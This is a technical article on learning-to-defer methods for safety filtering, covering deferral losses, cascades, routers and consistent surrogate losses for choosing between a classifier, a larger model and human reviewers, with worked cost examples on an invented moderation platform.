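# Learning to defer among classifiers, stronger models and human reviewers in safety filtering

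## Choosing who makes the safety call

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from data when to hand off a decision. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) handles some inputs itself and passes others to a more capable model or a person. In safety filtering, the decision is whether a post, a prompt to a chatbot or a chatbot's reply is harmful enough to block.

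Online platforms already divide the work in roughly this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out inappropriate content that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, uses moderation as its running example and explains why the division persists. Platforms have to automate because of the number of messages, but moderation policies are vague and change often, a message may refer to an event off the platform, and irony or metaphor can reverse its meaning. Both models and people make mistakes on such messages.

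A typical filter can use three kinds of decision-maker. The cheapest is a small classifier, often a guard model, which is trained to label prompts, responses or posts as harmful or acceptable. It runs on every input and costs close to nothing each time. A larger model uses more computing and adds delay. Human review requires wages and takes minutes, and reviewers' time is limited. The literature uses "expert" for any fixed decision-maker to which the system can hand a case, so the term covers both the larger model and the human reviewer. The deferral rule is the function that selects the decision-maker for each input.

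Whoever decides can let a harmful post through (a miss) or remove a post that broke no rule (a wrongful block). These errors seldom matter equally, so a platform must weight each one to compare decision-makers. A hypothetical platform might give a miss a weight of 10 and a wrongful block a weight of 4.

### The deferral loss

The quantity to minimise is the deferral loss: the error and the fee charged to whichever decision-maker handled the input. Mozannar and Sontag write it for one expert in a general form. If the classifier decides, the system pays for the classifier's error, if there is one. If the expert decides, the system pays the expert's cost, which may depend on the input, the true label and the expert's answer. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, extend the loss to any number of experts. A natural choice, they suggest,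 is to let the cost of handing input x with true label y to expert j be

cⱼ(x, y) = αⱼ × [expert j is wrong about x] + βⱼ

The bracket equals 1 when the expert's answer differs from y and 0 otherwise. αⱼ is the weight on the expert's errors, and βⱼ is the fee for asking the expert. On the invented platform, the weight is 10 when y is "harmful" and 4 when y is "harmless", for both the classifier and the experts.

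The loss does not count mistakes that the classifier would have made on posts it passed on. The classifier can be very bad at judging sarcasm without penalty, provided that it passes sarcastic posts to an expert who judges them better.

### The lowest expected cost at each input

Nobody knows the true label when the decision falls due, so the rule has to work with expected costs. Let p(x) be the probability that a post with features x is harmful. For a yes-or-no decision, two numbers describe an expert's reliability: sensitivity, the share of harmful posts that the expert catches, and specificity, the share of harmless posts that the expert leaves alone. Both can differ from one kind of post to another. Handing the post to expert j then has the expected cost

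costⱼ(x) = 10 × p(x) × (1 − sensitivityⱼ(x)) + 4 × (1 − p(x)) × (1 − specificityⱼ(x)) + feeⱼ

The classifier can allow or block the post itself without a fee. Allowing it has an expected loss of 10 × p(x), and blocking it has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − p(x)). Blocking therefore has the lower expected loss once p(x) exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates the standard result behind this calculation, which is that when the two errors have unequal losses, the best threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

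The Bayes-optimal rule is the one that would have the lowest expected loss if all these probabilities were known. At every input, it takes the option with the lowest expected error cost plus fee. This minimises the average loss over all traffic because a rule free to take any form can choose at each input independently of the others. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for one expert, equal error costs and no fee, where the rule reduces to deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a fee c, so its rule defers only if the expert's probability of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than c.

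For a post with a 20% chance of being harmful, the classifier's best choice is to allow it, at an expected cost of 2.0. A large model with sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.90 and a fee of 0.05 has an expected cost of 0.67, made up of 0.30 for misses, 0.32 for wrongful blocks and the 0.05 fee. A human reviewer with 0.95 on both measures and a fee of 0.50 has an expected cost of 0.76. The reviewer makes fewer errors, but the savings don't cover the higher fee, so the post should go to the large model.

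Suppose instead that the post uses coded language, an innocent-looking phrase that insiders read as a slur, and that the large model catches only half of the harmful posts of this kind. The large model's cost rises to 1.37, and the human becomes the best choice even though p(x) is still 20%. The table shows these cases and two others.

| Post | Allow | Block | Large model | Human reviewer | Cheapest |
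|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of harm, plain language | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | Large model |
| 20%, coded language the large model often misses | 2.00 | 3.20 | 1.37 | 0.76 | Human reviewer |
| 20%, slang that neither expert understands | 2.00 | 3.20 | 2.65 | 3.10 | Allow |
| 1%, plain language | 0.10 | 3.96 | 0.46 | 0.70 | Allow |

When a post has a 1% chance of being harmful, the classifier has the lowest expected loss of any decision-maker, at 0.10. A human reviewer's expected loss would be 0.20 even without a fee. Among a thousand such posts, about ten are harmful, and a reviewer with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly blocks around fifty of the others. Sending every post to the most accurate person available would make this filter worse and more expensive.

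Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a mistaken deferral decision increases the expected loss by exactly the difference between the chosen option and the best one for that input. Sending the plain 20% post to the human instead of the large model adds 0.09, while letting the classifier keep it adds 1.33. An approximate rule can therefore be nearly as good as the optimal one if its mistakes fall on inputs where the options have similar expected losses.

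### Why the classifier's own doubt is not enough

Deferral grew out of the older reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the relation between a system's error rate and its reject rate. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' formulation, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each rejection a constant penalty c, which is below one half. The best system then rejects an input whenever the probability of the most likely label is no higher than 1 − c. With two labels, harmful and harmless, and c = 0.2, it rejects every post whose probability of harm lies between 20% and 80%.

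Chow's rule depends only on the classifier's confidence, which is right when rejecting a case costs the same whatever the case contains. In moderation, a rejected case goes to someone who may be good or bad at that kind of case, so the cost can vary. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that the cost of rejection may vary but reports that the literature typically assumes it is constant.

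The third row of the table shows how the assumption can lead to a bad deferral. The post is in slang that neither the large model nor the reviewer understands, so each is right half of the time, whatever the correct label is. The classifier is also unsure, and with a suitable constant c, Chow's rule would defer the post. But deferring raises the expected cost from 2.00 to 2.65 or 3.10, because it adds a fee for a decision that is no better than chance. Low confidence indicates how much room there is for improvement, but not whether the next decision-maker can do better.

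Repairing Chow's rule takes only a small formal change, which is to let the cost c(x) vary by input, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does. If c(x) equals the expert's probability of error on x plus the fee, Chow's rule becomes the deferral rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues. The difficulty then lies entirely in determining c(x), which requires knowing where the expert fails.

Still, confidence alone often works well in practice, and Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain why. Ranking cases by the classifier's confidence is optimal when the expert is equally likely to err on every input, because only that confidence then varies. Similarly, each expert's sensitivity and specificity are fixed for plain-language posts on the invented platform, so the best choice depends only on p(x). The best policy is to allow a post when p(x) is below about 5%, ask the large model up to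 about 31%, ask the human up to about 77%, and block the post above that.

The same paper identifies cases where deferring on confidence fails. One is when the expert is a specialist, excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest, and a confidence rule forwards the wrong posts to it. Another is label noise. If the recorded labels for some group of inputs are close to random, the classifier's confidence there is low but a stronger model does no better, so each deferral wastes the fee. In moderation, many borderline posts could form such a group because a vague policy gives no settled answer on them.

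Any rule based on p(x) also needs a sound estimate of p(x). If the classifier gives a coded post a 1% chance of harm when the real chance is 20%, the system calculates an expected loss of 0.10 instead of 2.00 and allows the post without expert review. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that such probabilities can be hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) recounts a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one.

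### From one expert to several

The name "learning to defer" comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). The paper replaces the constant penalty in the rejection loss with the actual loss of the decision-maker who receives the case. If that decision-maker has the same loss on every example, the two problems are identical, so the reject option is a special case of deferral. In the paper's medical example, a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma would pass such cases to a doctor under a reject option. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

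Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers on two real datasets, one on reoffending by criminal defendants and one on patients' health. In one scenario, they gave the decision-maker information that the model lacked, then flipped its answers 30% of the time for one subgroup (younger defendants or male patients). This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model, but the best deferring systems still beat either one alone. These systems deferred more often on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable, and at each rate of deferral they were more accurate than systems trained with a constant penalty.

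The result supports the principle, but the test was easy because the researchers tied the weakness to age or sex, which were among the model's inputs. A human moderator's blind spots may not correlate with anything in the text of a post.

Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test closer to moderation, using 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They again simulated the expert, this time with a higher error rate on tweets in African-American English. Their classifier alone averaged 89.5% accuracy, and the combined system reached 92.9%. A rule given the expert's true reliability for each group reached 93.2%, so there was little left to gain. A simpler method, which estimated the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately and used whichever was higher, reached 92.4%. On this task, accounting for the expert's reliability seems to have mattered more than the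 exact method.

Mozannar and Sontag also measured a disparity that accuracy does not show, the gap between the two groups of tweets in the share of acceptable tweets wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, and an expert simulated to be equally reliable on both groups had a gap of 0.03. Combining them with the simpler confidence method produced a gap of 0.449. The deferral loss is a total over all posts and has no term for how errors are distributed between groups, so a rule can lower the total while concentrating wrongful blocks on one community. Madras and colleagues had addressed this by adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss.

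The early work had only one expert, but a filter with both a large model and a human reviewer has two. Several groups began studying the case of multiple experts around 2021. Mao and colleagues treat each expert as an extra label, so a system with two real labels and two experts has four possible outputs: allow, block, ask the large model, or ask the reviewer. The four columns in the table above give the costs of these outputs, and the optimal output for a given post is the one with the lowest cost.

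### Routers, cascades and coverage

The deferral rules described so far are routers, which choose the decision-maker in a single step. A router uses the input and whatever the initial classifier has computed, without first consulting the stronger model or a human reviewer. A cascade orders the decision-makers from least to most resource-intensive, and each either decides or passes the case on. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of systems that choose among language models, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) stress that a router has to predict from the query how well each model would do, while a cascade can also use the answer a model has just given and signals such as its confidence. They add that production systems often combine the two.

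On the invented platform, neither the cascade nor the router is better for every post. Suppose a cascade runs the large model on the plain post with a 20% chance of harm, accepts a verdict of "harmless" and sends a verdict of "harmful" to the reviewer. After "harmless", the chance of harm drops to 4%, and allowing the post has an expected cost of 0.40. After "harmful", it rises to 68%, high enough to justify the reviewer's fee. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the cascade's expected cost is 0.58, against 0.67 for the best router. On the coded post, the large model's verdict is too weak to change the decision, so the reviewer has to look at the post either way. The cascade incurs both fees, for a total expected cost of 0.81, while a router could send the post straight to the reviewer for 0.76. Setting the thresholds along such a sequence is a separate problem.

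Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, describe the same two restrictions in general terms: a router cannot reconsider its choice, and a cascade cannot skip a stage. They also prove that the best router under a fixed budget picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its estimated cost, where the budget determines λ. If quality means the negative of expected harm from errors, this is the Bayes-optimal rule again, with λ converting money or delay into units of harm. When two models tie, the optimal router may need to choose between them at random so that spending meets the budget exactly.

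Coverage is the share of inputs decided without passing them to a given more expensive stage, so a coverage figure means little unless that stage is specified. For example, the platform might receive 1,000 posts, of which 900 have a 1% chance of harm, while the other 100, made up of 80 plain posts and 20 coded ones, each have a 20% chance. The optimal router leaves the 900 to the classifier and sends the 80 plain posts to the large model and the 20 coded posts to the reviewer. Coverage is then 90% if deferrals to either the large model or the reviewer are counted, and 98% if only those to the reviewer are. The total expected cost is about 159, compared with 290 if the classifier decides everything and 709 if the reviewer does.

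A rule based only on the classifier's confidence could not distinguish the coded posts from the plain ones. Its best policy would be to send all 100 uncertain posts to the reviewer, for a total cost of 166. Accounting for each expert's weaknesses lowers that cost by only about 4%, but it cuts the number of reviews from 100 to 20. Which figure matters depends on whether the platform can hire more reviewers at the stated price. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, a cap on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to some fee per deferral. The reviewer's fee of 0.50 can therefore represent the scarcity of reviewers' time as well as their wages, and it has to rise when that time runs short.

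These calculations assumed that p(x), the sensitivities and the specificities were known. A real system has to estimate them or learn the choice directly from past cases. Dekoninck and colleagues identify the quality of such estimates as the critical factor in whether routing and cascading succeed. When a system learns the choice directly, the usual gradient methods can't minimise the deferral loss because it jumps whenever the chosen option changes. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

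## Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The deferral loss is flat between its jumps, so gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, has no slope to follow. Suppose a model on the hypothetical platform gives a harmful post a score of 1.2 for "allow", 1.1 for "ask the large model", 0.3 for "block" and 0.2 for "ask the reviewer". The system takes the highest-scoring option, so it allows the post and incurs the loss for a miss. Raising the large model's score to 1.15 changes neither the decision nor the loss, but once that score passes 1.2, the system asks the large model instead and the loss changes in a single jump.

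Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that minimising the deferral loss directly is NP-hard even in simple settings, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Smoothness alone doesn't make a surrogate loss suitable, because if its minimum corresponds to a bad deferral rule, better training leads to that rule more reliably.

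### What the surrogate has to guarantee

Let R(h) be the expected deferral loss of a model h over all traffic, and S(h) its expected surrogate loss. R\* and S\* are the lowest values that any function could reach, so R\* is the loss of the Bayes-optimal rule. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution of posts, labels and expert answers,

S(h) → S\* implies R(h) → R\*

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the deferral loss to its minimum. Consistency gives no rate at which the deferral loss approaches its minimum, so a model whose surrogate loss is nearly minimal might still defer badly. It also refers to the best function of any kind, while training searches only a limited class of models H, such as neural networks of a certain size.

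An H-consistency bound addresses both gaps. Its basic form is

R(h) − R\*(H) ≤ f(S(h) − S\*(H))

where R\*(H) and S\*(H) are the lowest values within H, and f is a non-decreasing function with f(0) = 0. The full inequality, as Mao and colleagues state it, adds a "minimizability gap" M(H) to the difference on each side. The gap exists because one model has to serve all inputs. It is the lowest expected loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the average loss if H could supply a different member for each input. The gap is zero when H contains every measurable function. For a small class it can be positive, and the right-hand side then stays above zero even when training reaches S\*(H).

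Realizable H-consistency covers the case where H contains a perfect system, one whose classifier and deferral rule together make no errors. The requirement is

if R\*(H) = 0, then S(h) → S\*(H) implies R(h) → 0

Mozannar and Sontag argue that this property can matter more in practice than Bayes consistency, because a guarantee about the best possible function may be of little use when the model class doesn't contain that function. A surrogate loss can have either property without the other.

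### One score for every label and every expert

The standard construction puts the classifier and the deferral rule into one model with K + J outputs, one for each of the K labels and one for each of the J experts. For a neural network this means adding J outputs to the last layer. Options 1 to K are the labels, and option K+j is "defer to expert j". Let h(x, i) be the score of option i, and h(x) the option with the highest score. With square brackets used as before, the deferral loss is

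[h(x) ≠ y] × [h(x) ≤ K] + Σⱼ cⱼ(x, y) × [h(x) = K+j]

Mao and colleagues turn this into a sum of ordinary classification errors. When the system defers, its output is the number of an expert, which can't equal the label y, so [h(x) ≠ y] is always 1. The first term is therefore the same as [h(x) ≠ y] − Σⱼ [h(x) = K+j]. Collecting the terms for each expert gives

[h(x) ≠ y] − Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) × [h(x) = K+j]

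Since [h(x) = K+j] is 1 − [h(x) ≠ K+j], this equals

[h(x) ≠ y] + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) × [h(x) ≠ K+j] − Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y))

The last sum doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. Each remaining term is a classification error in which the "right answer" is either the true label or one of the experts. Machine learning already has good smooth substitutes for classification error. If ℓ(h, x, i) is such a substitute when the right answer is i, the surrogate for deferral is

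L(h, x, y) = ℓ(h, x, y) + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) × ℓ(h, x, K+j)

A training post can therefore have several right answers. For example, if the large model labels a harmful post correctly, the reviewer labels it incorrectly, and neither has a fee, the large model's cost is 0 and the reviewer's is 1. Training then raises the scores of "block" and "ask the large model" with equal weight and gives no weight to "ask the reviewer". A fee of 0.05 for the large model would lower the weight on "ask the large model" from 1 to 0.95.

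The best-known losses in the field are special cases. Let ℓ be cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It first converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, an operation called softmax:

qᵢ = exp(h(x, i)) / Σₖ exp(h(x, k))

The loss for right answer i is then −log qᵢ. If an expert's only cost is its error, 1 − cⱼ is 1 when expert j is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the surrogate becomes

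−log q_y − Σⱼ [expert j is right] × log q_{K+j}

With one expert, this is the loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020, the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two labels. With several experts, it is the softmax loss from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022), the first paper to prove consistency for that case. Mao and colleagues generalised the result by showing that any ℓ with an H-consistency bound for ordinary classification yields a deferral surrogate with such a bound.

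For cross-entropy, their bound is

R(h) − R\*(H) ≤ √2 × (J + 1) × √(S(h) − S\*(H))

provided that the best model in H does as well on the surrogate as the best function of any kind. With two experts, guaranteeing a deferral loss within one percentage point of the best requires a surrogate loss within about 0.000006 of its minimum. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give a smaller constant, √(2(J + 1)), for experts whose only cost is their error, which relaxes the requirement to about 0.000017. Since the minimum itself can be around 3.6, as it is in the example below, no real training run would certify either figure. The bounds establish that the surrogate points in the right direction and at what rate errors can shrink, but they are too loose to predict how a particular filter will perform.

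### What cross-entropy learns

For cross-entropy, a short derivation shows why the construction works. Fix an input x. Let ηₖ be the probability that its true label is k, and aⱼ the probability that expert j labels it correctly. The expected loss at x is

−Σₖ ηₖ log qₖ − Σⱼ aⱼ log q_{K+j}

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ, because the label probabilities sum to 1 and each expert adds its own accuracy. Dividing by that total turns the weights into a probability distribution and the expression into the cross-entropy between this distribution and q. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so at the minimum

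qₖ = ηₖ / (1 + Σᵢ aᵢ) and q_{K+j} = aⱼ / (1 + Σᵢ aᵢ)

Every option's share has the same denominator, so the option with the largest share is the one with the highest label probability or expert accuracy. Choosing it is therefore Bayes-optimal when all errors are equally bad and consulting an expert adds no penalty.

The plain-language post from the earlier example has a 20% chance of being harmful. The large model is right about such posts 89% of the time and the reviewer 95%, so the denominator is 1 + 0.89 + 0.95 = 2.84.

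| Option | Probability of being right | Share at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.80 | 0.282 |
| Block | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| Ask the large model | 0.89 | 0.313 |
| Ask the reviewer | 0.95 | 0.335 |

The system defers to the reviewer. The large model was the better choice when the platform's fees were counted, but this version of the loss omits them.

### Estimated accuracies above 100%

A platform may also want to know how reliable the chosen expert is. It could use an estimate of aⱼ to decide which posts need a second opinion or to rank posts when reviewers are short of time. Since the experts' shares sum to Σaᵢ / (1 + Σaᵢ), subtracting that sum from 1 leaves 1 / (1 + Σaᵢ), and division recovers the accuracy:

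aⱼ = q_{K+j} / (1 − Σᵢ q_{K+i})

For the reviewer in the table, this gives 0.335 / 0.352, or 95%.

The formula is exact at the minimum, but a trained network only gets close to it. Softmax allows the experts' shares to add up to anything below 1, and as their sum approaches 1, the formula's denominator approaches 0. With one expert, any share above one half produces an estimated accuracy above 100%. With several experts, an error in one expert's share also distorts the estimates for the others. If the network gives the reviewer 0.05 too much, taken from the shares of the two labels, the reviewer's estimated accuracy rises to 127% and the large model's rises from 89% to 104%, even though the large model's own share was exactly right.

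The deferral decision can still be correct despite this, because it depends only on which share is largest, but calibration gets worse. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, an expert is right on 70% of the posts for which the system estimates that expert's accuracy at 70%. Verma and colleagues measured how errors spread between experts using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. They simulated four experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax system's calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step. Such a system would overstate the reliability of a reviewer who is no better than chance.

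Capping the estimates at 100% does little good. Cao and colleagues point out that a capped estimate is still overconfident, and that choosing a lower cap would require knowing the expert's accuracy in advance. They trace the problem to the symmetry of the loss, which treats all K + J options alike, however they are numbered. But the label probabilities must sum to 1, while each expert's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. They prove that any symmetric ℓ in the standard construction leads to the same unbounded estimates, with or without softmax.

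### One-vs-all and asymmetric softmax

The one-vs-all loss treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question: is the label k, and is expert j right? Verma and colleagues extended it from one expert to several. Let φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)), which is small when t is large and positive. For each expert, the loss adds φ(h(x, K+j)) if the expert is right and φ(−h(x, K+j)) if it is wrong, and it treats the true label and the other labels in the same way. The estimated accuracy of expert j is then

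1 / (1 + exp(−h(x, K+j)))

This always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on any other expert's score. The loss is Bayes-consistent too. Its disadvantage is that the classifier treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so the label probabilities need not sum to 1 until training reaches the minimum, and "harmful" and "harmless" could both come out above one half. Montreuil and colleagues object that such numbers are a poor basis for comparing the classifier with the experts.

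Asymmetric softmax, which Cao and colleagues propose, keeps a proper distribution over the labels. It applies ordinary softmax to the K label scores alone. For the expert, let E be the exponential of its score, T the exponential of the highest label score, and U the sum of the exponentials of the remaining label scores. The estimates are

most likely label: T / (T + U)

expert's accuracy: E / (E + U)

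Leaving T out of the second denominator puts the two estimates in the right order. Both fractions have the form z / (z + U), which rises with z, so the expert's estimate is higher exactly when E is greater than T. The option with the highest score therefore has the highest estimated chance of being right. The training loss is the cross-entropy for the label plus a binary cross-entropy for whether the expert is right. Cao and colleagues prove that the excess deferral loss is at most √(2 × excess surrogate loss), and that the same bound holds for the classifier's errors on all inputs, including those it would defer. A filter that has to keep running when no reviewer is available needs the second bound.

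They compared the losses on the hate-speech tweets that Mozannar and Sontag used, with one expert simulated from annotation data. The table gives averages over five runs. Coverage is the share of tweets that the classifier decided, and calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy.

| Loss | Errors | Coverage | Calibration error | Errors with deferral capped at 10% |
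|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in the standard construction | 8.7% | 70.2% | 4.0 | 25.5% |
| One-vs-all in the standard construction (symmetric) | 8.7% | 69.9% | 1.8 | 24.2% |
| One-vs-all for deferral (asymmetric) | 9.6% | 77.2% | 1.7 | 16.5% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 82.0% | 1.5 | 15.1% |

For moderation, the main gain is in coverage, the share of tweets the classifier decides itself. Asymmetric softmax sent 18% of the tweets to the expert instead of 30% and made no more errors. The advantage grew when the researchers capped deferral at 10%, because systems that deferred more then had to decide many tweets they would have passed on. The calibration results fit the theory less well, since the symmetric one-vs-all loss has the fault that the theorem describes but had almost as low a calibration error as the asymmetric version. Much of the improvement over softmax seems to have come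 from treating each class and the decision to defer as separate yes-or-no questions.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Verma and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 system between 4 and 20 identical simulated experts, the calibration error was about 2% with the one-vs-all loss and 4.5% with softmax. One-vs-all was also more accurate with 12 or fewer experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20. On hate speech, their systems performed about equally well with either loss. The estimates were more useful for choosing groups of experts. With ten simulated experts, only one or two of them reliable, a majority vote among a group chosen using the estimates reached about 90% accuracy, while a vote among the five top-ranked experts stayed below 80%.

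Asymmetric softmax still uses the label scores to estimate the experts' accuracy, so errors about the experts affect the training of the classifier. Montreuil and colleagues show that this interference can grow with the number of experts. They separate the two tasks completely, with softmax for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert:

−log p_y − (λ/J) × Σⱼ (yes-or-no cross-entropy for expert j)

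Here p_y is the estimated probability of the true label, and λ sets the total weight on the experts. The system compares the highest label probability with the highest estimated accuracy. The constant in the consistency bound is the larger of 2√2 and √(2J/λ), so it doesn't grow with the number of experts J if λ grows in proportion to J.

### Why blending experts is a different problem

A mixture of experts looks like a natural alternative. Hemmer and colleagues proposed one for deferral in 2022, in which the model gives a weight w₀ to the classifier and wⱼ to each expert, with all the weights adding up to 1. Training minimises

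−log(w₀ × p_y + Σⱼ wⱼ × [expert j is right])

In use, the system hands each case to the decision-maker with the largest weight.

Verma and colleagues state that this loss is inconsistent. Their printed proof reverses an inequality, but a small example confirms the claim. Suppose that harmful and harmless are equally likely for some post, so the classifier can do no better than 50%, and that the only expert is right 60% of the time whatever the label. The Bayes-optimal rule defers. By symmetry, the best the classifier can do in the mixture is to give each label a probability of one half. If the classifier's weight is w, the mixture gives the true label a probability of 1 − w/2 when the expert is right and w/2 when it is wrong. The expected loss is

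−0.6 × log(1 − w/2) − 0.4 × log(w/2)

which is lowest when w/2 = 0.4. The classifier therefore gets a weight of 0.8 and the expert 0.2, so the system keeps the post and is right half of the time.

The error arises because the loss is computed on a blend of the classifier's and the expert's predictions, while the system acts on only one. Training keeps some weight on the undecided classifier because relying wholly on the expert would make the loss infinite whenever the expert was wrong. For posts like this one, the mixture therefore defers only if the expert is right more than 75% of the time, although anything above 50% should be enough.

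Mozannar and Sontag had already proved that a related mixture loss, which extends the work of Madras and colleagues, is not Bayes-consistent, although it is realizable H-consistent for linear models and neural networks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a system trained with this loss learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

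### Misses and wrongful blocks at different prices

The consistency results so far concern a deferral loss that assigns a loss of 1 to any classifier error. In the loss of Mao and colleagues, the experts' costs can depend on the true label as long as each lies between 0 and 1, but the classifier's term, [h(x) ≠ y], is the same for false positives and false negatives.

That matters on the hypothetical platform, where a miss costs 10 and a wrongful block 4. Consider a post with a 40% chance of being harmful, written in slang that neither expert can judge better than a coin toss. Allowing it has an expected cost of 4.00, blocking it 2.40, asking the large model 3.25 and asking the reviewer 3.70, so the platform should block it. The platform has to divide the experts' costs by at least 10.5, the cost of a reviewer's miss plus the fee, to use the loss of Mao and colleagues. Dividing by 10.5 reduces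 the large model's expected cost to 0.31 and the reviewer's to 0.35. The classifier's expected cost is 0.40 for allowing the post and 0.60 for blocking it, because the loss counts only how often it errs. Even a perfectly trained system would therefore pay to send the post to the large model instead of blocking it.

If there are no fees, reweighting the training examples solves the problem. The platform multiplies the whole loss by 10 for each harmful post and by 4 for each harmless one. When the loss is minimized, the share for "block" is proportional to 10 × 0.4 = 4.0, the share for "allow" to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the share for each expert to half their sum, or 3.2. "Block" correctly has the largest share.

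Fees complicate this method. When an expert is wrong and also charges a fee, choosing it costs more than the classifier's own error would, and its weight in the loss becomes negative. The bound of Mao and colleagues doesn't cover that case. A more general loss by Mozannar and Sontag avoids it by starting from the full cost of every option. For each training post, the weight of an option is the cost of the most expensive option minus its own cost, and the loss is

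−Σᵢ (highest cost − costᵢ) × log qᵢ

The table shows these weights for two training posts. Both experts classify the harmful post correctly, but the large model wrongly blocks the harmless one.

| Training post | Allow | Block | Large model | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: costs | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Harmful: weights | 0 | 10 | 9.95 | 9.50 |
| Harmless: costs | 0 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.50 |
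| Harmless: weights | 4.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.55 |

No weight can be negative, and when the training loss is minimized, each option's share is proportional to its expected weight. The option with the lowest expected cost therefore has the largest share, however many experts there are. However, the shares now depend on costs as well as probabilities, so the formula for recovering an expert's accuracy no longer applies. A platform that wants to find both the lowest-cost option and each expert's accuracy has to estimate the label probabilities and each expert's miss and wrongful-block rates separately, then calculate the costs.

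Mozannar and Sontag, Verma and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all counted every error equally in their hate-speech experiments. Their results provide no evidence of how well training with the reweighted losses works when harmful posts are rare and missing one is a serious error.

### Where the guarantee stops

Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that joint training isn't needed for consistency. The simpler method from their tweet experiment, which trains the classifier and the estimate of the expert's reliability separately, is also consistent, because the best label for a post is the same whether or not an expert is available. They argue for joint training on the grounds that data and models are limited, so the classifier should spend its capacity on the cases that the expert handles badly.

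One test of joint training used artificial data with two groups of cases. The expert followed the best possible rule for one group, and the model could only draw straight boundaries. Over 200 trials, the best jointly trained version was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. But its loss ignored the true label of every example that the expert got right, which makes the loss inconsistent. For example, if a post's label is certain and the expert is right 60% of the time, minimizing this loss gives the label a score of 0.4 and deferral a score of 0.6, so the system defers a case that the classifier would always get right. With a model class this limited, the inconsistent loss was still more accurate than the consistent one, which did no better than separate training.

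The consistent loss helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute part of the difference to training one network instead of two. Montreuil and colleagues partly return to the simpler method of separate training by using separate outputs, so that the classifier and the expert estimates influence each other only through any layers they share.

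The standard loss requires knowing whether each expert would have been right on every training post, but expert answers are often scarcer than labels. When Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 images, they trained a model to predict the human's errors and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separate training and about 95.2% for the human alone. The classifier handled only 52% of the images.

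One term in their finite-sample bound shrinks only as the number of training examples that the expert gets wrong grows. If a reviewer is wrong on 5% of 10,000 posts, the system has only 500 examples from which to learn where the reviewer fails. The bound also assumes that training finds the lowest deferral loss on the sample, which is computationally hard. The cross-entropy surrogate is convex in the scores but not in the weights of a neural network, so gradient descent may not reach its minimum either.

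The guarantee is weaker when the model class is limited, even with unlimited data. Mao reports that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proved in 2023 that neither the original softmax loss nor one-vs-all is realizable H-consistent. A model class can therefore contain a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule that training with these losses fails to find. The H-consistency bounds still hold, because the surrogate's minimizability gap can remain positive in such a class, in which case errors can persist under the bounds.

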